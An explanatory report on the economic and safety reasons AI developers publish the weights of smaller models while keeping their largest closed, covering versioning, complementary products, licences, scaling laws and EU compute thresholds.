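OpenAI said it released gpt-oss because open models complement the ones it hosts, help smaller organisations and poorer countries that can't easily use proprietary AI, and spread technology built in the United States. It recommended its API to developers who wanted image input or built-in tools. Two days after the release, it launched GPT-5, whose weights it kept closed.

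In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests, because nobody can recall weights once they are out. OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for harmful uses and concluded that even this version stayed below its "high" threshold for dangerous capability. This is good evidence that OpenAI cared whether the model was dangerous. It explains why OpenAI was willing to open a model of that size, but not why it chose the size. OpenAI did not say that a model with 300 billion parameters would have reached the threshold.

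OpenAI does not appear to have released a larger successor to gpt-oss. In October 2025 it published versions of the same two models adapted for content moderation. In August 2026 it was still using gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of its own chip, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

### Two ceilings and one GPU

The two companies' largest open models differ almost fourfold in parameters, but they need about the same amount of memory.

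| | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 31 billion | 117 billion |
| Active parameters | 31 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 64 gigabytes, uncompressed | roughly 60 gigabytes, at about four bits per weight |
| Fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU | yes | yes |
| Arena score at Gemma 4's launch | 1451 | 1354 |

The Arena scores come from a chart on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page. The Decoder reports a similar ranking on GPQA Diamond, where Artificial Analysis measured 85.7% for Gemma and 76.2% for gpt-oss. Google's model is eight months newer, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

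Hardware is a better explanation for the sizes than safety, and it is the one both companies give. If they had been trying to stay below a dangerous level of capability, it would be a strange coincidence for both to stop at models that fit on the same GPU. Google says it chose the sizes of Gemma 4 to suit particular devices, from phones to workstations. In jeffmcjunkin's discussion thread *Google releases Gemma 4 open models*, a commenter who claimed to work on the Gemma team was asked about larger versions and described the choice of size as a mix of what the team could achieve technically and what would excite users.

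Hardware is a much weaker reason for Google not to release a larger Gemma. Google owns one of the largest clouds, which could easily host a 300-billion-parameter Gemma, and in the launch post it advertises that cloud to developers who need more computing power for Gemma.

The companies also publicly distinguish their open models from their closed ones. Google describes Gemma as a complement to Gemini, and Farabet says in his talk that Gemini is for complex reasoning through a cloud API, while Gemma is for devices and customisation. This is close to a commercial explanation for keeping the largest model closed, although neither company says a larger open model would reduce its sales.

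Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also gave a safety reason in a 2024 podcast interview. He said that openness was fine for the models of the time but would become dangerous within a few years as AI became better at acting on its own. He suggested that developers might open only models about a year behind the best, and said Google was roughly doing this with Gemma. Such a rule would limit how advanced an open model is, not how many parameters it has. The rapid improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is also much more consistent with this rule than with a fixed danger threshold.

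### What remained closed in December 2026

Google still keeps its Gemini weights closed, and OpenAI keeps its GPT-6 weights closed. OpenAI's list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 contains several new GPT-6 models and an image generator, but no open weights.

OpenAI now has a strong safety reason to keep at least one GPT model closed. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. 吴 (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI offered it first to businesses in a trusted-access programme, planned to extend it to API customers and subscribers within days, and put tighter limits on some of its advanced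 hacking abilities. If OpenAI published the weights, people running the model themselves could remove those limits.

The rating can't explain why OpenAI also withheld the weights of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, because Astra is the first model it has placed at this level. OpenAI may have had other safety concerns about the earlier models, but it was already selling access to them. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, so safety and revenue are both reasons to keep it closed, and OpenAI's choice doesn't show which would prevail if they conflicted.

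Company documents are poor evidence on that question. Companies write launch posts to promote the models they release, and Google and OpenAI have little reason to describe the larger open models they considered and rejected, or the sales they expected to lose. Google's silence about Gemma's dangerous capabilities is just as hard to interpret, because the technical report would look the same whether Google tested Gemma 4 for help with weapons and found nothing worrying or decided that a model weaker than Gemini didn't need the test.

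## The commercial reasons for opening small models and selling the large one

A company that cared only about profit could have good reasons to give away its small models and sell its largest one. Economists worked out most of these reasons decades ago, while studying newsletters, software and DVD players. Their work also helps in judging a company's motive, because it predicts how a company seeking only profit would act when, for example, a rival opens an equally good model, and a company that feared misuse would sometimes act differently.

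### Selling one product in several versions

Versioning means offering a product at several levels of quality and price, so that customers sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian recommended it to sellers of information in a 1998 article. Ito (2001), in *Information Is a Service, Not a Product*, summarises their advice as pricing each version by its value to the customer, not its production cost.

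In notes to their book *Information Rules*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) imagine a seller with 100 customers, some of whom are in a hurry. The table shows the most each customer would pay.

| | 40 impatient customers | 60 patient customers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate version | $100 | $50 |
| Delayed version | $40 | $30 |

If the seller offers only the immediate version, its best price is $50. Everyone buys, and it earns $5,000. It can earn more by also selling the delayed version for $30. An impatient customer would gain $10 from buying that version, so the seller can charge up to $90 for the immediate one without making impatient customers switch to the delayed one. Forty sales at $90 and sixty at $30 bring in $5,400.

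Selling the large model while opening the small ones is versioning by size, which works if customers with valuable, difficult tasks will pay a lot more for the large model. A developer that sells its newest model and opens its previous one is similarly versioning by delay.

Sellers sometimes make the cheaper version of a product worse on purpose. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, found that manufacturers often do this to charge different prices, and that it can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, gives the example of a DVD player that Sharp made worse than another version by hiding one of the controls.

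McAfee shows that the strategy is unprofitable if the reduced version is worth the same proportion of the full product to every customer. In Shapiro and Varian's example, the delayed version is worth 40% of the immediate one to impatient customers but 60% to patient ones, so the customers with the most money to spend also lose the most by taking the delayed version. The proportion plausibly varies between customers for language models too, because a small model may summarise emails almost as well as a large one but fail at a software task that takes a day.

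Most small models are not damaged goods in the strict sense, because the developer trains them separately and they cost less to run. Alibaba's open version of Qwen3.8-Max is a closer match, because it is the same size as the paid version but reads only text. The download contains no vision weights, so users can't restore vision by changing a setting.

### What it costs to make one version free

Versioning explains why a developer would offer several sizes, but not why it would charge nothing for the small ones. If the seller in the example gave away the delayed version, impatient customers could get $40 of value for free, so they would pay at most $60 for the immediate version. The seller's maximum earnings would fall from $5,400 to $2,400.

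The same subtraction applies to models. Suppose a firm values a developer's large model at 100 and its small one at 40, and both cost the same to run.

| Situation | Value of the best free model | Most the firm will pay for the large model |
|---|---|---|
| No free model exists | 0 | 100 |
| The small model is free | 40 | 60 |
| The free model improves | 80 | 20 |
| A rival opens an equal large model | 100 | 0 |

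In the last row, the firm may still pay somebody to host the model and provide support, but it won't pay for the model itself. The developer can increase the most the firm will pay by improving its large model. If the free model is worth 80 and the large one rises to 140, the firm will again pay up to 60. A developer that sells its best model therefore has a commercial reason to keep its free ones somewhat less capable. Demis Hassabis also suggested keeping open models behind, by about a year, but for safety reasons.

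The ceiling depends on the best free model from any developer. If a rival has already given away a model worth 80, a developer loses almost nothing by opening its own model worth 80 or less. A company that cares only about profit should therefore be willing to open models up to roughly the level of the best open rival, and should want to sell anything well above it.

Meta's pricing fits this account. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) judged Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 roughly as good as GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, for general tasks. Meta priced it just below GLM 5.2, and Kan and colleagues suspected this was intentional.

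In early 2025, OpenAI was charging $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1 when DeepSeek offered the open-weight R1 for $0.55. Du (2026) concludes from this gap, in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost. Yet OpenAI charged $10 for its next model, o3, a few months later, so customers would still pay a high price for a model better than the open-weight alternative.

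Du also finds that the prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed no steady trend. This evidence is weaker because the sample has only 12 flagship prices and Du sorts models into tiers partly by price, so a flagship that became cheap enough would no longer count as one.

Customers don't calculate as precisely as the firm in the illustration. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Customers may have been paying for the extra performance, for reliability, or to avoid the trouble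 of switching.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's data, suggests that price has little influence on use, with a 10% lower price associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But the figure comes from comparing different models, and cheap models are often worse, so it probably understates how much customers care about price. Usage has also shifted since the study. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading US developers handled 23% of OpenRouter's tokens by July 2026, down from 64% in January 2025. Total use of these models had still grown almost fortyfold.

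### Giving away one product to sell another

A developer can make up for the lost sales if the free model increases demand for something else it sells. Economists call two products complements when people want more of one as the other gets cheaper. Cloud computing is a complement to a free model because the model needs computers to run on.

*The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected developers who used open Qwen models on their own machines to need Alibaba's cloud for larger jobs. Alibaba wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. In the spring of 2026, it said it would keep releasing open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paying customers. This combines versioning, in which Alibaba charges for the better models, with complements, in which the free models increase demand for its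 cloud.

Mistral has a similar reason to give models away. According to *Mistral AI* (Burton and Maini, 2025), the company sells computing power from European data centres, as well as its platform and help with adapting models.

Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. They also need connections to other tools, up-to-date information, enough chips, software that manages the model's work, and a company that accepts legal responsibility. Publishing the weights gives away none of these. Older software companies profited from free software in a similar way, and Microsoft now sells Linux, which it once opposed, as part of its cloud.

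Meta's case is harder to explain because advertising pays for its AI and, as Kan and colleagues point out, it has no cloud business comparable to Google's. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a cloud business. In its theory, a company that opens a model gives up sales but gets a better model sooner, because outsiders improve it, and can then use it in its own products. A small company has too few products to benefit much. A company that owns nearly all the possible products gains little from outsiders because it already does most of the work itself. Companies in between, including the largest technology companies, have the most reason to open their models.

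Complements can also favour opening the largest model. People can run a 30-billion-parameter model on a laptop without renting cloud computing, but almost everyone who wants to use a model with 2.4 trillion parameters has to rent the hardware. A company with a big cloud business should therefore be especially willing to open very large models. Alibaba now fits this prediction, but Google, whose largest open model has 31 billion parameters, does not. Google could reasonably think that it earns more by keeping Gemini closed than it would from the extra cloud business.

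### Does opening a very large model mainly help competitors?

Zuckerberg worried in July 2025 that very large open models would mostly help Meta's competitors, because few others could run them. He was right that few can, since the largest open Qwen model takes up about 4.89 terabytes, enough to fill more than 60 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing the weights to four bits each would reduce this to about 16 chips.

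Serving a model to many customers takes more hardware than just holding its weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, according to Hyperstack, which rents out such chips. The chips cost the same whether they serve one customer or thousands, so the price per token is low only if many customers share them. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites a Reuters report that, for this reason, most users are unlikely to run the model themselves.

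Cloud companies can run an open model without having to recover the cost of training it. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* explains that Chinese developers of open models had earned money only through their own APIs, while other companies captured some of the revenue. BestHub, a technology site, attributes stricter licences to cheap coding subscriptions, including Alibaba's, that cloud companies had built on other developers' open models. Zuckerberg's claim therefore has some truth, especially for a developer without a large cloud of its own.

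A developer can limit the problem with a licence. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 and required companies that host models for others to reach a separate agreement with it if their total revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. According to Interconnected, almost every cloud company that resells models passes this threshold, and Moonshot will probably receive a share of the revenue. Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already offering the model on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens. The licence may have discouraged them from undercutting Moonshot, or they may have had similar costs.

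Competing hosts can also be useful to the developer. Within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers, so other companies could serve customers it would have turned away. Moonshot had kept its first model closed, but it attracted so little interest that the company opened the weights of later generations, according to Interconnected.

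Opening a model is more likely to hurt than help rivals that sell similar ones. Taboga compared share prices between 15 and 17 July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Shares in Zhipu, which develops GLM, fell by 35.1% and those in MiniMax by 17.1%, while shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI, fell by 0.7% and 1.3%. These figures don't isolate the effect of opening a model. Moonshot had promised the weights but did not publish them until 27 July, so investors may have been reacting mainly to a strong new competitor. Company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks and fighting between the United States and Iran also affected the market that week.

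Opening a large model mostly helps companies that host models and harms companies that sell similar ones. A developer that restricts who can host its model keeps part of the benefit, so Zuckerberg's objection is weaker in that case than it was for Llama, which had a more permissive licence. Competitors can still learn from the model's outputs and published design.

### Formal models and data on release decisions

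Besides the theory, Habibi looked at what developers had done. On a 100-point benchmark, a model that scored 10 points higher than the best open one was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Companies were 14% to 18% less likely than other organisations to open a model, but the largest technology companies were 20% more likely to do so than other companies.

The effect of a quality lead matches the pricing illustration, but we would see the same effect if developers were worried about safety, because a model far ahead of the open ones is more likely to add a new danger. The difference between large technology companies and other companies is more informative. Complements explain this difference well, while a safety explanation would need the largest companies to be less worried about misuse. But Habibi published the study in January 2025, before any of the 2026 releases.

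Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, show why a profit-seeking developer might reverse its policy. They model a developer that sets its fee and its level of openness, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. Its customer builds an application on the model and learns from experience how to adapt it. Openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, but also makes it easier to switch to the competitor's. The best policy depends on how much the customer's experience is worth:

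- If it is worth little, the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, so it is fully open and charges a high fee while it can.
- If it is worth more, the developer becomes less open to stop the customer from switching.
- If it is worth a great deal, the developer lowers its fee to encourage use. The customer's experience then makes leaving costly, so the developer can afford to be more open again.

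If customers' experience became steadily more valuable, a developer could close its models and later reopen them for profit alone, even if the danger had not changed. Meta and Alibaba did roughly this, but nobody has shown that this was why.

Both this model and *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treat openness as a position on a single scale. Neither describes a company that opens one size of model and sells another, so the older work on versioning is still the closest match to the practice.

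### What each motive predicts

A developer can want both profit and safety. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, combines them in one formula for what a developer gains from a release policy *r*:

U(r) = π(r) − χJ(r)

Here π is the developer's profit and J is the expected harm to the world, with later harm counting for less. The number χ is the share of that harm the developer takes into account, whether from conscience or from fear of lawsuits and a bad reputation. It ranges from 0, for a developer that cares only about profit, to 1, for one that counts all the harm as its own loss.

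Suppose that opening a model would lower profit by 10 and add 50 units of harm. The developer keeps the model closed whatever weight χ it puts on harm, so outsiders can't infer its motive from the decision. If opening would instead raise profit by 10, the developer opens the model when χ is below 0.2 and keeps it closed when χ is above 0.2. Outsiders can learn about motive from a release decision only when the more profitable choice is not the safer one.

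The details of a release can still be informative. The table compares a developer that cares only about profit with one that cares mainly about preventing misuse.

| | Mainly profit | Mainly safety |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opens a model when it has something better to sell, or when closed access no longer earns much | Opens a model when tests, safeguards or outside defences make the release acceptable |
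| Stated reasons | Adoption, customers, competition | A particular danger, and what would have to change before release |
| Testing | Concentrates on performance; may promise a release before safety results are in | Tests for dangerous capabilities, including after fine-tuning, before promising a release |
| Licence | Restricts competing hosts and large companies | Relies little on the licence, because criminals can ignore it |
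| A rival opens a similar model | Opens its own to keep users, since there is less revenue to lose | Opens its own only if the rival's model already provides the same dangerous capabilities |

The safety column draws on recommendations from people who worry about misuse. Özcan and colleagues want developers to base release decisions on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation before release.

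A company's stated reasons for keeping a model closed are the least reliable evidence of its motives. In Habibi's theory, a company with a large lead may benefit from slowing down open competitors, so it has a commercial reason to warn the public about open models. But a company that sincerely believes open models are dangerous might give the same warning.

### Applying the predictions to the recorded cases

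The licences fit the commercial explanation best, since Meta, Alibaba and Mistral all placed restrictions on companies that wanted to host their largest open models. However, these terms show only that the companies wanted to protect revenue once they had decided to open the models. They don't rule out that the companies had safety concerns before then.

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss until it had tested a harmfully fine-tuned version, so its approach to testing is consistent with a safety motive. That motive fits Meta and Mistral less well, because both promised to publish weights when they had not yet reported safety results for the release. Alibaba published no comparable tests for Qwen3.8-Max.

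Timing and responses to rivals are much less decisive evidence of whether a company's motive is commercial or safety. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 strengthened both the commercial and the safety case for opening Qwen3.8-Max. It reduced what Alibaba could earn by keeping the model closed, and also the harm Alibaba could prevent, since, as Commey argues, withholding a model delays only people who can't get a substitute. Keeping a clear leader such as GPT-6 Astra closed is just as ambiguous, because the model's lead lets OpenAI charge a high price and also makes its hacking ability a new danger.

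Neither explanation fits Muse Spark well. Kan and colleagues report that when Meta launched it as a closed model in April, it trailed two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Meta therefore had little to gain from selling it, by the logic of the pricing illustration. The safety reason was also weaker than the high-risk rating suggests, because an open model had done about as well on Meta's weapons tests. Meta may have been protecting later models it hoped to sell, or it may just have been cautious.

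## Why parameter count is an uncertain measure of danger

A developer that closes only its largest model for safety reasons is using size to decide which model is dangerous. Size is a reasonable first guess because the larger of two models trained in the same way is usually more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm. But a model's abilities also depend on its data, its later training and how people use it, and these can outweigh a large difference in parameters. The European Union instead uses training compute, which depends on the amount of data as well as model size but has many of the same weaknesses.

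### What scaling laws predict

Researchers who train many models of different sizes find that prediction error falls in a regular way as the models and their training data grow. They call the formulas that describe this pattern scaling laws. A common form is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from their training runs. Each doubling of N shrinks the second term by the same proportion, so the absolute gain gets smaller every time. Doubling N does not change the third term, so a huge model can still predict poorly if it was trained on too little text.

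These constants hold for one way of building and training models. A better architecture or cleaner data changes them, so the same formula can't rank models from developers who use different methods.

Low loss is also an imperfect sign of dangerous ability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) write that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they consider compute "a very crude proxy for risk". On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although performance on some of these tasks recovered with further scaling.

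Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of any one skill. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reports that skill at writing code has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved much more erratically. Researchers also often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training another model.

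A smooth improvement can also produce a sudden change in what a model is useful for. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack 12% of the time. At 95% per step it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A developer could predict the loss of its next model accurately and still not know which size would make such an attack practical.

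There is one good reason to expect size to matter for weapons in particular. Hooker notes that scaling up a model helps most with rare items in its training data, since small models already learn the common patterns well. Obscure technical details about pathogens or explosives are presumably rare, so a large model may retain some that a small one does not.

### What else determines a model's abilities

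Better data can make up for a large difference in size. Hooker gives the example of Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. The two models come from different developers and years, so the comparison doesn't show that small models often beat large ones within a family, where the developer usually shares data and methods across sizes. It does mean that "large" is not a fixed level of capability, since one company's medium model can be better than another company's largest.

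The choice of training data affects danger more directly than parameter count does. A developer can remove hazardous material from a large model's training data, or train a small model almost entirely on it. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools, such as models that predict protein structure, generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. A rule based on size could restrict a large chatbot that can provide little information about viruses, while leaving a small tool that designs proteins unrestricted.

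In a mixture-of-experts model, adding experts raises the total parameter count without necessarily making the model more capable. Developers can also sometimes remove parameters from a finished model without making it less capable.

Post-training can also improve a model a great deal. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% of the compute of the original training run. They doubt that this changes the ranking of models very much, because some of the techniques work better on large models and few would let a model skip several generations. This is a fair argument for using size to compare models within a family. But they wrote in 2024, before developers had made reinforcement learning on reasoning problems a major part of training, so the estimates may now be too low.

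Users can get more ability from a model of the same size by using more computation on each answer. They can let the model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. If a model finds a working exploit in 5% of independent attempts, someone who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, because an attacker can see whether the exploit worked. They work much less well for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

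*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computation at the time of use could make a weaker model as powerful as one trained with far more compute. It adds that gains from a given technique level off and that getting past the plateau takes substantial research, so someone with a GPT-4-level model and 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. Still, the developer of an open model cannot control how much computation its users run.

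Search and long inputs can partly make up for what a small model failed to memorise. A model with a search engine can look up a rare fact, and one that accepts very long inputs can read whole books on a subject before answering. Hooker points out that these additions require little or no extra training compute, and that search is especially relevant to biological and cyber risks, which depend on up-to-date knowledge. These additions weaken the argument that only a large model would know the obscure details, but they don't remove it, because the model must still recognise which documents matter and combine them correctly.

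Within one family, size is a fairly good guide to which model is the most capable, but a poor guide to whether that model is dangerous. The largest model in a weak family may be harmless, while the medium-sized model in a strong family may already be too dangerous to release.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute combines size and data in one number. For a language model, a simple estimate is:

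C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are needed to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for models that use all their parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should use the active parameter count, because each token passes through only those parameters.

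Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama 4 Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters. If we assume Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Behemoth had almost five times as many total parameters as the 405B, but on this assumption it took only about 1.4 times as much compute.

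The next table shows how many tokens each model would need to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 17.5 trillion |
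| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 39.7 trillion |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 53.8 trillion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 327 trillion |

Muse Spark Open has twice as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but needs almost ten times as many tokens to reach the threshold. The two smallest models would need far more text than developers normally use.

The choice between total and active parameters can determine whether a model's estimated training compute exceeds the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, which has a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters would give an estimate of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times the threshold. If only 4% of the parameters were active, as in Qwen3.8-Max, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

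Small models can also take more compute to train than larger ones. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters, took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP because its developer used 3.3 trillion tokens.

The formula covers only the main training run on text. It leaves out the extra arithmetic for very long inputs, the compute developers use to generate artificial training data, and the many practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. It also does not account for the quality of the data or anything users do after release.

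The Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute the formula leaves out, and to estimate it to within 30%. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But it need not count the compute used to train a larger teacher model. A small model can therefore stay far below the threshold even if much of its capability came from a model well above it.

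### The legal thresholds

The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the European market, for instance by harming public health or security. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having an equivalent impact. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the law as of 27 July 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold.

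The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

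Developers can contest the presumption by showing that their model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects that standard to rise over time, so a developer that opens an older model may have a better case than one that opens its newest. Safeguards count toward meeting the duties that come with the class, but not as a reason to leave it.

The Act normally exempts developers of open models from some obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They lose the exemption entirely if the model has systemic risk.

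The exemption also requires a free and open licence. Constantin explains that this rules out non-commercial clauses and user thresholds. The licences for Qwen3.8-Max, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 all restrict use by large companies or companies that host the model, so these models probably wouldn't qualify even if they had been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

US President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues recount. Meta's April 2026 safety framework uses the same 10^26 figure.

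### Could the thresholds encourage withholding?

A developer can't avoid the European duties just by keeping the weights closed, because offering a model through an API counts as placing it on the market, as publishing the weights does. Constantin concludes that developers of the most advanced models have the same obligation under any licence, though the paperwork differs.

Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Commission interprets the Act as covering models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A developer that keeps a very large model only to train its smaller ones might therefore have to comply, though how far this interpretation reaches is uncertain until the EU's courts rule on it.

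But the duties are harder to fulfil for an open model. The Commission expects developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but they can't monitor or correct copies on other people's computers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models recognises this problem and, according to Özcan and colleagues, encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. The added difficulty gives a cautious company some reason to choose an API.

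The way the Commission counts compute may also favour opening small models and closing the large one. A developer can train a large teacher, keep it closed, and publish a small student that stays below the threshold and qualifies for the exemption. The extra duties then apply at most to the teacher. This would be sensible if the student were reliably less dangerous, but its training compute doesn't establish that.

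Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to find ways to use less compute. This effect is probably small, since compute is expensive and developers already want to save it. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer that uses less compute without improving its methods will get a weaker model.

The releases of 2026 suggest that the law has not been a strong deterrent. Alibaba, Meta and Mistral all published the weights of their largest open models after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Qwen3.8-Max would have crossed the threshold after training on 17.5 trillion tokens, about half of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. None of the three companies appears to have cited the threshold as a reason for keeping a model closed.

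The law regulates people who modify a model after its release much less strictly. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this. The rule spares thousands of harmless businesses paperwork, but the original developer has to anticipate what others will do with the weights.

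### The dispute over compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and would then use capability tests to decide what precautions a developer must take. Their preliminary ratings of several measures show the trade-off.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium |
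| Training compute | Medium | High | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium |

Regulators can know a model's approximate training compute before its developer starts training, but they can't test the model's capabilities until it exists. Cloud companies can help verify the compute figure without seeing the developer's data or code. Compute also tracks cost, so rules based on it keep the regulatory burden off small developers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million in rented hardware, and 10^26 about $70 million.

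Hooker mainly objects that nobody has justified these particular numbers. Regulators will waste effort on harmless models if they set the threshold too low and miss dangerous ones if they set it too high. The Biden order had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and at least one model had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

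Fixed thresholds become less useful as training methods improve, since developers can get the same abilities from less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as other ways a model below the threshold can become more capable than its training compute suggests. Hooker proposes that regulators examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that includes tests for the risks they care about. This would keep the number of models to examine manageable, but a fixed percentage doesn't account for the number of dangerous models, which may be much higher in one year than in another.

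Heim and Koessler agree that regulators should update the thresholds, though not always downwards. Better methods are a reason to lower them. Regulators have reason to raise them if testing shows that models just above the threshold are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself.

Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute should not be the only measure of risk and that models' capabilities should be tested. They disagree mainly about how many dangerous models will fall below the threshold, and whether a simple number is convenient enough to justify missing them. Heim and Koessler have the better argument about where a regulator with few staff should start. Hooker's warning is more important for open weights, because if the threshold misses a dangerous model, nobody can withdraw it once it is public.

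Neither side's argument supports closing a model just because it is large. Heim and Koessler see a high compute figure as a reason to test the model, and they think the developer should decide what to do after seeing the results.

### Releasing models by tested capability

Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed with several levels of access, which would depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. They point out that the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025 included some about 400 times larger than others, so a single policy for all open models makes little sense. But they would assign access by risk, not by size. Their suggestions amount to roughly four levels:

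- If a model counts as low-risk under a credible standard, anyone can download it.
- If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific benefits, only vetted researchers can download it. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive data in this way.
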